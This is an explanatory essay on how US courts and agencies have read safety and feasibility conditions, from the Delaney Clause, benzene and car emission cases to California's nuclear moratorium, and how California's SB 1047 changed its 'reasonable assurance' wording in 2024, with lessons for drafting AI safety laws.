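The FDA had allowed foods containing small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, and James Delaney, a congressman from New York, wanted to prohibit any such allowance, as the Ninth Circuit recounts in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Under the Delaney Clause of the 1958 law, no additive "shall be deemed to be safe" if appropriate tests find that it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress added a nearly identical clause for color additives in 1960.

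FDA scientists still had to judge whether a test was appropriate and whether the substance had caused the tumors. If they answered yes to both, they had to refuse the additive, however little of it people would consume.

In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin under the clause, after Canadian scientists found bladder tumors in rats that had eaten large amounts of it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and dieters and diabetics protested. Congress blocked the ban that November and required a warning label instead. It repeatedly renewed the block, then dropped the label in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the process that caused the tumors in rats does not occur in people.

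Meanwhile the FDA was getting better at estimating the size of cancer risks. In *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, Cooper, a former FDA chief counsel, describes how the agency grew more confident from the early 1970s that it could use such estimates to reach acceptable decisions. The agency then used them to make exceptions to the Delaney clause.

### Two dyes and a reluctant court

In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for external use in cosmetics, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists, using cautious assumptions, had estimated a user's lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It claimed authority to make an exception for any risk below one in a million, citing the principle that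 the law does not concern itself with trifles.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals. In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), Judge Williams assumed for the purposes of the case that the estimates were accurate, and agreed that risks of that size were trivial. He noted that eating one peanut containing the FDA's permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days would carry a one-in-a-million risk. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used both dyes throughout their lives, the estimates imply that the red dye would have caused about 27 cases of cancer and that the orange dye would have had about a 1-in-80 chance of causing a single case.

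Williams nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance". For every other hazard, the color law required the agency to consider probable exposure and several other factors. For cancer, Congress had written only that the agency may not approve a dye that causes it. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, had told a House committee in 1960 that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen. Other witnesses had proposed an exception much like the one the FDA later claimed, and the committee had rejected it.

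The legislators also thought they were giving up very little. Delaney saw no value in color additives except "so-called eye appeal". This made it easier for the court to believe that Congress intended an absolute rule. The cosmetics industry warned that the same reading of the food clause could outlaw vitamins C and D, calcium and protein, all of which had caused cancer in animal tests. Williams replied that the exemption for ingredients recognized as safe might cover them, and that Congress would presumably act if it did not.

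The FDA had also argued that a dye with a trivial risk to people does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, even if it causes tumors in animals. The court rejected this as the same exception in another form.

Williams recognized that his ruling could make cosmetics less safe. A manufacturer might replace a dye that had a one-in-20-million cancer risk with one that had a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm, because the FDA could still approve the second dye. An industry group asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department opposed the request in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), and the Court turned it down.

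The FDA had more freedom under an exception to the Delaney Clause that Congress made for animal feed in 1962. Farmers may use feed that contains a carcinogen if a method approved by the agency finds "no residue" in the meat, milk or eggs. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*, an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, treats the definition of "no residue" as a matter for the agency's discretion. The FDA ties that definition to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Congress had let the agency decide how to measure compliance, even though "no residue" sounds as absolute as the rest of the clause.

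### Pesticides and the change of 1996

The Delaney Clause had wider consequences for pesticides, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates. The EPA could allow residues of a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops. But if drying or milling concentrated the residue above the limit for the raw crop, it counted as a food additive and the clause applied. In 1988 the EPA announced an exception for negligible risks, which GAO, the audit office of Congress, later described as generally a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or lower. The EPA used this exception to keep its approval of four carcinogenic pesticides, including benomyl on raisins and tomato products.

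The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set this decision aside in 1992. The EPA pointed out that the law could ban a pesticide that posed a tiny risk because it became concentrated in processed food, while allowing a more dangerous one that did not. Judge Schroeder answered that revising the law was "neither our function nor the function of the EPA".

In 1993 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. EPA officials then said that at least 32 pesticides might be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. Former EPA head William Reilly had warned that farmers might replace them with more harmful ones. An EPA notice explained that the agency generally did not allow a pesticide on a raw crop if the clause barred its residue in a food made from that crop. If the clause barred a pesticide's residue in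 raisins, for example, the EPA could end its use on grapes.

In 1996, the Food Quality Protection Act exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and applied one test to raw and processed food: "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure, including through drinking water and use at home. It also required an extra tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data showed that a smaller one was safe.

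The new law of 1996 relaxed the standard, but it also gave the EPA ten years to reassess all 9,721 existing residue limits. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993) had warned that replacing zero risk with negligible risk would fail unless the EPA's procedures also improved. By August 2006 the EPA had decided on 9,637 of the limits. It recommended revoking 3,200, changing 1,200 and keeping 5,237. Manufacturers had already given up many of the uses, so these figures overstate the effect of the new standard. Still, a flexible standard can remove many products from a market if an agency must apply it to all of them by a deadline.

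The Delaney Clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3 in food and drugs taken by mouth because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency acknowledged that the mechanism behind those cancers does not occur in humans.

### "Safe" in the workplace

OSHA's policy in the 1980 benzene case resembled the Delaney Clause because the agency presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe. But Congress had not written that presumption into the workplace law, and had asked only for rules "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". In the U.S. Supreme Court's plurality opinion, Justice Stevens reasoned that "safe" could not mean "risk-free", since people don't call driving or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk at the existing limit before lowering it.

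Stevens considered a one-in-a-billion risk plainly not significant and thought a one-in-a-thousand risk might well be. These examples are a factor of a million apart, and an estimate in the evidence falls between them. An industry witness had calculated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is at most one death a year for every 90,000 workers, or about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is close to Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example. OSHA had declined to rely on this estimate. It believed that nobody could measure the benefits precisely and that it had to choose the most protective limit anyway.

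Stevens was also concerned that OSHA's reading would have let the agency impose enormous costs for little benefit, because thousands of substances in American workplaces were known or suspected carcinogens. Justice Rehnquist, whose vote helped defeat the limit, thought Congress had given OSHA no guidance on how safe a workplace must be when no exposure was known to be safe. He would have struck down that part of the law as an unconstitutional transfer of legislative power. Opponents of a federal AI law that required models to be "safe" without defining the term could raise the same objection, though the Supreme Court has rarely accepted it.

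Justice Marshall, in dissent, objected that the plurality had made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. The delay that followed supports his point. OSHA later estimated that exposure at 10 parts per million throughout a working life would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers. In 1987, nine years after first issuing the limit of 1 part per million, it adopted the same limit again, this time with the finding the Court required. Other rules took less time. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld most of OSHA's cotton dust standard, holding that once the agency had found a significant risk, it did not also have to show that the benefits outweighed the costs.

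Judges could read "safe" to allow small risks because people ordinarily use the word that way. They had no similar freedom with "found to induce cancer", which refers to a test result, so the wording decided the outcome in the dye and pesticide cases. An AI law could create the same problem if it banned any model that testers found to give help with a biological weapon. One dangerous answer could be enough to ban a model, even if the information was already in university libraries.

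### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals other than drugs, food additives and pesticides. Under the original law, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical. It had to submit any test data it already had, but did not have to run new tests. If the EPA took no action within the review period, which it could extend to 180 days, the company could begin production, much as drug companies could before 1962.

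This left the EPA with little evidence. It generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could demand tests, which was difficult without tests. In 2005 congressional auditors reported that only about 15 percent of the notices included health or safety test data. The EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 (11 percent) of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted.

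In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production could begin. If the agency finds that a chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company may start production. If the EPA has too little information, or believes that the chemical may present such a risk, it must issue an order that protects against the risk. The order may limit how the company uses the chemical, require protective equipment for workers or require testing. Production can usually start once the company accepts the conditions. The EPA may not consider cost when it judges the risk. If it misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding.

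"Not likely to present an unreasonable risk" is mild wording, but requiring the EPA to make a formal safety finding on every submission had a large effect. By the agency's account, it had made such findings on only about 20 percent of submissions under the old law. In the first few months under the new one, the number of chemicals under review rose from about 300 to more than 600. Congressional auditors later found that between 2017 and 2022 the EPA typically finished fewer than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days. In May 2025 the agency said that more than 500 new chemicals had been waiting longer than the law allowed.

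The EPA has seldom banned a new chemical outright. It has more often allowed production under conditions, and some companies have withdrawn their notices. So the reform mainly caused delay, which would matter more in AI. A manufacturer may sell a new chemical for decades, while a developer often replaces its best model within a year. A year-long review could take up most of the time in which a model is worth selling.

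Under the European Union's "no data, no market" rule, part of a 2006 regulation known as REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a chemical a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information on its hazards. Larger quantities require more information. The agency checks that the registration is complete, but it does not have to find the chemical safe before the company can sell it. Companies had registered more than 21,000 substances by the 2018 deadline for chemicals already in use. A developer could probably meet a similar rule for AI by running a prescribed set of tests and filing the results, even if the results did not show that its model was safe.

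### What made safety possible to demonstrate

Companies could meet most of these requirements because Congress and the agencies had limited what companies had to show. A drug company has to address the uses on the label, and a food company asks permission to put a certain amount of an additive in certain foods. Neither has to predict everything a customer might do with the product.

These products also have a dose, which makes it possible to estimate very small risks. Observing a one-in-a-million cancer risk would require testing millions of animals, so toxicologists give a few hundred animals a high dose and calculate what would happen at a lower one. Suppose a dose causes tumors in one animal in ten, and the risk falls in proportion to the dose. One hundred-thousandth of that dose then carries a risk of one in a million. The assumption that risk is proportional to dose may be wrong, but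 regulators often use it because they expect it to overstate the risk at low doses. Government scientists used this kind of reasoning to estimate the risk of Orange No. 17 at one in 19 billion.

Companies and regulators also largely agreed on which tests to run. Toxicologists had standard animal studies with known weaknesses, and the agencies could say in advance what evidence they wanted. Without such agreement, a company cannot know whether it has done enough testing, and the agency can always ask for another study.

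Finally, the agencies chose thresholds below which they would ignore a risk. For food, the FDA and the EPA often used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. OSHA has treated a risk of one death per 1,000 workers over a working life as significant. Its 1987 benzene limit still left an estimated risk of about ten per 1,000, partly because the law requires only what is feasible. These figures differ so widely because they reflect policy as well as science. The law can also bar an agency from using such a threshold, as it barred the FDA in the case of the two dyes.

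A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of uses and no dose. A legislature could choose a tolerable level of risk for AI as easily as the FDA chose one in a million, but developers would still lack a way to show that a model stayed within it.

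## When courts treat an unmet condition as a prohibition

Legislators sometimes set a condition that nobody can meet when the law passes. California set one for nuclear power in 1976, and no company has started building a nuclear plant there since. Congress set one for car manufacturers in 1970, and they met the main limits several years late.

### California's nuclear condition

In June 1976 California's voters rejected Proposition 15, which would have blocked new nuclear plants unless, among other things, someone developed a permanent way to dispose of their waste. State legislators had passed an alternative package of laws that would take effect only if the proposition failed.

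One of these laws bars the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until it finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of permanently disposing of high-level waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission must then report its finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding. LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* lists four exempt reactors, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre.

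No approved method of disposing of spent fuel existed in 1976, and the fuel, which stays radioactive for thousands of years, was filling pools at reactor sites. The utilities Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison challenged the law in 1978. A new plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, so a utility would have had to spend millions of dollars without knowing whether the state would let it finish. Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before filing its first notice with the commission.

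Judges usually refuse to hear a challenge to a rule until its effects are clear. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), Justice White of the U.S. Supreme Court let a challenge to California's nuclear waste condition proceed, although the state had not yet explained what would count as "demonstrated". He called the condition a moratorium and thought that making the utilities wait for a ruling would cause them real hardship.

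White found, however, that the challenge to a companion rule came too early. That rule required the commission to check, plant by plant, whether there would be "adequate capacity" to store spent fuel temporarily, and nobody could know whether the commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. He also declined to treat the state's other certification rules as a moratorium, because they mostly required utilities to supply information.

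AI laws could differ in the same way. A law that kept every frontier model off the market until someone demonstrated a method of controlling such models would stop all developers at once, and they could probably sue immediately. If a law instead told an agency to judge whether each model's safeguards were adequate, it might not stop anyone, and a developer would probably have to wait for a refusal before suing.

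### Why the moratorium survived

The utilities argued that the Atomic Energy Act had displaced the condition; they did not ask the Court to decide whether it was fair or achievable. White agreed that a state could not block nuclear plants on safety grounds, because Congress had left radiation safety to federal regulators, who had decided that construction could continue despite the waste problem. But Congress had let the states decide whether they needed a power plant and whether it made economic sense.

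California said its purpose was economic, because without permanent disposal the pools might fill up and force reactors to close, making nuclear power expensive and unreliable. White accepted this explanation without investigating the legislators' motives. He reasoned that states could already refuse individual plants on economic grounds, and that Congress could step in if they abused that power. He concluded that Congress had left the states enough authority for nuclear power to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons".

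The wording of the California law mattered. Proposition 15 had cited the threat to California's land and people, and it would have made the state judge whether a disposal method was safe. The law that took effect required only that a federally approved method exist. Both would have stopped the same plants, but the Court would probably have struck down the one that mentioned safety. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, thought this distinction was a mistake and would have let a state refuse nuclear plants even out of fear of a meltdown.

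*California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the decision surprised many observers because the Court usually sided with federal nuclear regulators. The decision shows that a de facto ban can be lawful. White called the condition a moratorium but upheld it because no federal law took the choice away from California. An AI developer that proved it could not comply with a state safety law would likewise still need to show that the law conflicted with a federal statute or the Constitution, and courts rarely strike down business regulation just because it is harsh.

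### Fifty years of waiting

The condition looked temporary in 1983. A few months earlier Congress had passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which set a schedule for building a permanent repository, and White thought this might persuade California to allow new plants. The Senate had voted to declare conditions like California's satisfied, but the House left that provision out, partly to avoid affecting the case.

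The federal government then missed its 1998 deadline to begin taking the waste, and in 2010 the Obama administration abandoned Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the site Congress had chosen. The Energy Commission has never made the required finding. A 2020 CalMatters opinion article, *California needs leadership on nuclear waste*, describes 73 canisters of spent fuel that will stay indefinitely at the closed San Onofre plant.

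It is hard to tell how many plants the law prevented, because utilities across the country had stopped ordering reactors by the late 1970s. *States in Energy Regulation* (1983) cites a *New York Times* article on the decision headlined "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban". The law matters more when companies want to build again. Wisconsin repealed a similar condition in 2016, as did West Virginia in 2022, and Kentucky changed its law in 2017 to require a plan for storage instead of permanent disposal. California's legislators voted in 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon open until 2030 but left the moratorium in place.

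Disposing of spent fuel is probably possible, since Finland has built a deep repository for it. But a California utility could not have met the condition however much it spent, because only the federal government could approve a method. This is the main reason the law worked as a ban and did little to encourage a solution. An AI law would have the same defect if it made release depend on approval from an agency with no staff to review applications, or on an official testing method that nobody had a duty to write.

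### Forcing car makers to invent

*Technology-forcing* laws also demand something that companies cannot yet do, but they set a deadline and make the companies responsible for finding a solution. In 1970 Congress required manufacturers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by at least 90 percent by the 1975 model year. A manufacturer could ask the EPA for a single one-year suspension, but it had to establish that effective technology was not available. The EPA had to find that the company had tried in good faith and that a suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare. The EPA also had to consider a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and it could grant the suspension only if the study had not indicated that the technology was available.

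Ford, General Motors, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo applied in 1972 for a suspension of the emission limits. The evidence covered about 500 test cars from manufacturers and their suppliers. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which cars had to comply. The Academy concluded that the technology was not yet available. The EPA still refused the suspension because it predicted that the three largest companies could comply in time.

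The EPA predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions after 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. The Academy used a factor of 2.5. For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, the EPA used 0.8, which implied that the cars would become cleaner as they aged. If a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would give 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, under the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's would give 0.75, over the limit. For General Motors, the EPA had no suitable test car, so it combined the emissions of a GM engine with the performance of catalytic converters tested mainly on Fords.

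In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit sent the EPA's decision back to the agency. He agreed with the EPA that technology did not have to be available in 1972 to count as "available", since engineers could keep improving it before production began. The companies had to prove that it would not be available, but only by a preponderance of the evidence, and their failed tests were enough unless the EPA had a reliable reason to expect better results. The EPA then had to show that its method of prediction was sound, which it had not done.

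Leventhal set the degree of proof by comparing the harm each possible mistake would do. An EPA official had argued that if the agency wrongly refused to suspend the limits, it could relax them later, but that it probably could not undo a wrongful suspension. Leventhal answered that late relaxation would punish the company that had worked hardest to comply. Ford seemed to be ahead, and could have ended up selling cars that cost more and drove worse than those of rivals the government had let off. The Academy expected a year's delay to add little pollution, because the 1974 rules had already reduced hydrocarbons by 80 percent and carbon monoxide by 69 percent compared with uncontrolled cars. A wrongful refusal therefore looked more harmful than a wrongful suspension.

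He also doubted that the government would ever enforce the law by stopping car production, since about one in seven American jobs depended on it. But he accepted that the law could require manufacturers to offer fewer models and engines if they could still meet basic demand for passenger cars, because the "driving preferences of hot rodders" did not outweigh clean air.

Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges were poorly qualified to examine "dynamometer extrapolations". He would have required the EPA to let the companies question its methods before the agency decided.

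In April 1973 the EPA granted the suspension but set interim limits stricter than those for 1974. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. Manufacturers did develop the technology, but Congress and the EPA had to move the deadline several times. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect with 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit with 1981 models.

### When impossibility is no defense

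Congress was stricter about the quality of the air itself. The 1970 law required each state to write a plan that would meet national health limits within three years of the EPA approving it. Missouri's plan limited sulfur dioxide from coal plants, including Union Electric's three around St. Louis. The company did not challenge the EPA's approval within the 30 days the law allowed. It obtained one-year variances, which temporarily allowed it to exceed the limits. Two of these had expired by the time the EPA notified the company in 1974 that it was violating the plan. Union Electric then argued in court that compliance was technologically and economically impossible.

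The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company in *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976). Justice Marshall wrote that Congress meant claims of infeasibility to be "wholly foreign" to the EPA's decision on a state plan. A Senate committee had said that existing polluters should meet the standard or close down. Marshall reasoned that if the EPA could reject a plan as infeasible, nobody would find out whether the pressure to comply would have produced a solution. Companies could raise feasibility with the state when it wrote the plan or considered a variance, as long as this did not seriously delay clean air. Justice Powell, joined by Chief Justice Burger, agreed that the law required this result. But he thought Congress would have struck a different balance if it had fully realized that the law could shut off a city's electricity.

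Kramer, in *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments*, calls the choice "all-or-nothing" because a polluter had to develop the technology or shut down. Yet Union Electric's three plants kept operating for decades. Congress loosened the deadlines in 1977, and officials rarely closed a major power plant for missing one. Los Angeles still does not meet federal ozone limits.

Repeated extensions may teach companies to wait for the next one. Leventhal thought a narrow exception could make a rule firmer, because officials can enforce a strict limit more consistently if they have a lawful way to handle a genuine failure. That depends on keeping the exception short and making the company prove that it tried. Interim limits also help, because they require the company to make progress during the extra time.

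California's nuclear law set no deadline for solving the waste problem and gave utilities no way to obtain temporary permission, so by default they could build no nuclear plants while the problem lasted. The clean air laws let companies keep selling cars and electricity while they worked on a solution, but the public breathed the pollution in the meantime.

### Tests for an effective prohibition

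Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, local governments can regulate where phone companies put their equipment, but their rules may not "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" service. Congress did not define when a rule has that effect, and judges have disagreed about how to tell.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and nearby states, was the hardest on phone companies. In a 1998 case about Virginia Beach, it held that the wireless part of the law targeted blanket bans and general policies, so refusing one tower did not count as a prohibition. The First Circuit, in New England, required a company to show that further reasonable efforts to get permission would almost certainly be fruitless. In *Town of Amherst v. Omnipoint* (1999), it ruled against a company that had pressed essentially one plan, for tall towers, without seriously exploring others.

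Other courts ask whether a refusal leaves a significant gap in coverage and whether the company has proposed the least intrusive way to fill it. To decide whether there was a gap, the Third Circuit asked whether people in the area could get service from any provider, while the Ninth Circuit looked only at the company's own network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has the broadest test. Under its 2018 interpretation, a local rule is an effective prohibition if it "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete on fair terms. A rule can do this by hindering the company from expanding or improving a service it already offers.

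Suppose a city refuses a tower that would give one company faster service in an area where two rivals already offer good coverage. Under the Fourth Circuit's early test or the Third Circuit's test, the refusal would not be a prohibition. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, the result would depend on how poor the company's own service was. The FCC might well find a prohibition.

Much of the argument about AI bills reflects the same disagreement. If a safety law forced small developers out but left three large companies offering frontier models, the public would still have the technology, much as drivers in Leventhal's case would still have had cars. But a small developer could fairly call the law a ban on its own business. Critics who call a bill a ban should therefore say whom it would stop.

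Courts also distinguish between a power to refuse and an actual refusal. In *Sprint Telephony v. County of San Diego* (2008), a company used the Telecommunications Act to challenge a permit process that required detailed applications and gave officials wide discretion. The Ninth Circuit had earlier held that a possible prohibition was enough to invalidate a local rule. It overruled that position and upheld the process because officials could use their discretion to grant permits as well as refuse them. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that challenged a new licensing law before any decision had been made under it, though the Act does not protect AI developers.

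### Who decides what vague words mean

Seven weeks after the California decision, the Supreme Court considered nuclear waste again in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage would release no significant radioactivity. Environmental groups objected that nobody had built a repository, so the assumption was uncertain. The D.C. Circuit agreed and struck down the assumption.

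The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent. Justice O'Connor noted that the NRC had openly discussed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions about other releases. She wrote that the agency was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", and that on such questions a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

Within two months, the Court allowed California to stop nuclear plants over the unsolved waste problem and allowed the NRC to license plants despite it. In both cases the justices mainly asked whom Congress had put in charge of the decision. This is good evidence that the decision-maker matters more than the wording of the standard.

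Deference to an agency's scientific predictions is different from deference to its reading of a statute. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from an agency's experience.

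The decision left agencies considerable room. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out that courts still give significant deference to agencies' findings of fact and to decisions that a statute leaves to their discretion. In a passage the Cato Institute quotes, Roberts wrote that Congress can grant such discretion with a term that "leaves agencies with flexibility", such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Congress can also tell an agency to define a term, and one of his examples was a law that requires companies to report a "substantial safety hazard", as the NRC defines it. A judge then checks that the agency has stayed within the limits Congress set and has reasoned properly. In a 2025 case about the environmental review of a Utah railway, the Supreme Court again distinguished interpreting a statute from exercising discretion under it.

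*Loper Bright* has also made the meaning of "effect of prohibiting" less settled. The Ninth Circuit upheld most of the FCC's 2018 order in 2020, when *Chevron* still applied. In 2025 the Supreme Court held in another case that trial judges are not automatically bound by the FCC's reading of a statute, so they can now decide for themselves whether the FCC's test or an older one is right.

### Drafting an AI statute

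If Congress required frontier models to be "safe" and said nothing more, a judge would have the final say on the word's meaning. If it required them to be "safe as the agency defines by regulation", the agency would decide, within any limits Congress had set. "Reasonable assurance" is probably closer to the second kind because it includes "reasonable", one of the words Roberts mentioned, but he did not say that every statute using that word gives an agency discretion. *Loper Bright* concerns a federal law on how courts review federal agencies, so state courts follow their own rules when they interpret a state AI law.

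The word "demonstrated" would also cause problems. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Rule Making in Action* describes large disagreements over whether engineers have demonstrated that a pollution control is commercially feasible, because equipment that works under some conditions may fail under others. Similarly, an AI safeguard can stop every amateur in a test and fail against an expert a week later. A statute would need to specify which test counts or who chooses it.

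Congress could avoid an open-ended moratorium like California's by copying parts of the 1970 car law. It could set a limit and a deadline for meeting it, and allow one short extension for a developer that proved it had tried to meet the limit and that no adequate safeguard was available. During the extension, the developer could offer its model only to vetted customers. This would make developers responsible for solving the problem, and it would work only if they could solve it through their own research.

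The car case gives AI developers less support on whether to grant the extension itself. Leventhal favored the manufacturers because a year of extra exhaust would do modest harm. Releasing a dangerous model a year too early could do far more damage than holding it back, so the same comparison could favor refusing an extension. Like Hand's formula in negligence law, the comparison depends on the probability of disaster. Nobody can yet estimate that probability well, so the outcome would probably depend on which side had the burden of proof.

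## How California's SB 1047 changed its safety wording in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the version of the bill that both houses passed that August, lists ten rounds of amendments. Two of them replaced the phrase for how sure a developer had to be about safety, and another changed what the developer had to be sure of. The bill's author, its enforcer (the state attorney general) and the catastrophes it aimed to prevent stayed much the same. This makes SB 1047 a useful test of how much wording matters in an AI safety law, though other changes made at the same time complicate the comparison.

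### "Reasonably exclude the possibility"

The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to cause a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without it.

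This was a very hard test for a frontier model, mainly because of the conditions attached to the phrase. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and consider how others might later modify the model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out. The developer also had to decide before training, when it had no model to test.

Developers of models behind the frontier could make the determination more easily. They could do so if their model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, and would be no more capable than it in general. They could also compare their model with one that already had a determination, much as most makers of medical devices compare a new product with an older one.

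The developer would make this decision itself and certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would review certifications and issue guidance but not license models. A developer that made an honest mistake could stay within the law by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the bill's other requirements.

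A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and follow official guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a document setting out its tests and safeguards. After training, it had to test the model to see whether it could now make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model if it used reasonable safeguards and certified its compliance to the state every year.

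Two other clauses contained the actual prohibition. They required the developer of such a model to "refrain from" training or releasing it if there remained "an unreasonable risk" that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The strictest phrase in the bill was therefore a condition for qualifying for lighter rules, while the only ban depended on "unreasonable risk", a term familiar from negligence law. A developer that could not rule out a dangerous capability could still release its model if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

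### "Reasonable assurance"

By June, legislators had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. In the June 5 text, they replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". A developer claiming the exemption now had to provide reasonable assurance that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. They also added a definition under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

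The change probably lowered the confidence that a developer needed. Suppose a company was 95 percent sure, based on its evidence, that a planned model would have no hazardous capability. It could hardly claim to have ruled out such a capability, but a court might accept 95 percent as reasonable assurance. The definition did not settle whether that was enough, because it only made clear that the highest levels of confidence were not required. Nuclear regulators can use the same phrase without a percentage because they also have detailed regulations. The Frontier Model Division would have had to write the equivalent for AI, and the bill gave it until July 2026 to publish benchmarks for the exemption.

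After June 5, the developer had to be sure of the same things as before, and it still had to predict, before training, what outside experts might later get the model to do. The April text had already required a safety and security protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a hazardous model or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms.

Under another clause, a developer's claim to the exemption was unreasonable only if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognized standards body, had identified it by the time of release. This is close to a standard of care, because it depends largely on whether the developer had kept up with what its competitors knew.

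Who had the burden of proof would have depended on the dispute. If the attorney general sued a developer over a missing safeguard, the state would normally have had to prove the violation. But courts usually expect a party claiming an exemption to show that it qualifies, so a developer relying on the bill's exemption might have had to justify its assurance.

### From capability to risk

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a group of trade associations, said the June 5 text put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could only find out by testing it. The chamber concluded that the bill "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". Its letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a June 18 hearing, *Safe and Secure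 Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

The chamber was wrong about the bill as a whole, because a developer could skip the exemption, accept the duties and start training. But its complaint that nobody could qualify for the exemption had merit. The committee's staff also found it confusing to ask for this judgment before a model existed, and they saw little sense in exempting some of the largest models from a law meant to cover them. The committee abolished the exemption, which left every covered developer under the full rules.

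The amended text of June 20 kept "reasonable assurance" but changed what had to be assured. The protocol now had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model "that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". Under the June 5 text, a developer could not get the exemption for a model that could guide an expert through making a dangerous virus, even if the model almost always refused to do so and had other strong safeguards. Under the June 20 text, the developer could argue that the refusals, along with monitoring and restricted access, kept the risk reasonable. Earlier versions already let developers without the exemption rely on safeguards, so the amendment mainly removed a test that frontier developers would probably have failed.

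The committee also strengthened the ban on release. Its staff noted that to "refrain" can mean to hold oneself back, so the earlier text arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release a dangerous model. The new text prohibited releasing a model, or using it commercially or publicly, if there was an unreasonable risk. The committee also replaced the clause about training at unreasonable risk with one calling for "other reasonable measures".

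From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before public use or release. This was the closest the bill came to requiring prior approval. The final text dropped the certificate requirement and instead required yearly audits from 2026.

The committee's staff wrote that the bill was neither a licensing scheme nor a ban on models above a certain size, and that it would prohibit the use of a model only in "extreme cases". They also noted that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power at which the bill would apply, so the arguments about compliance concerned models that nobody was known to have built.

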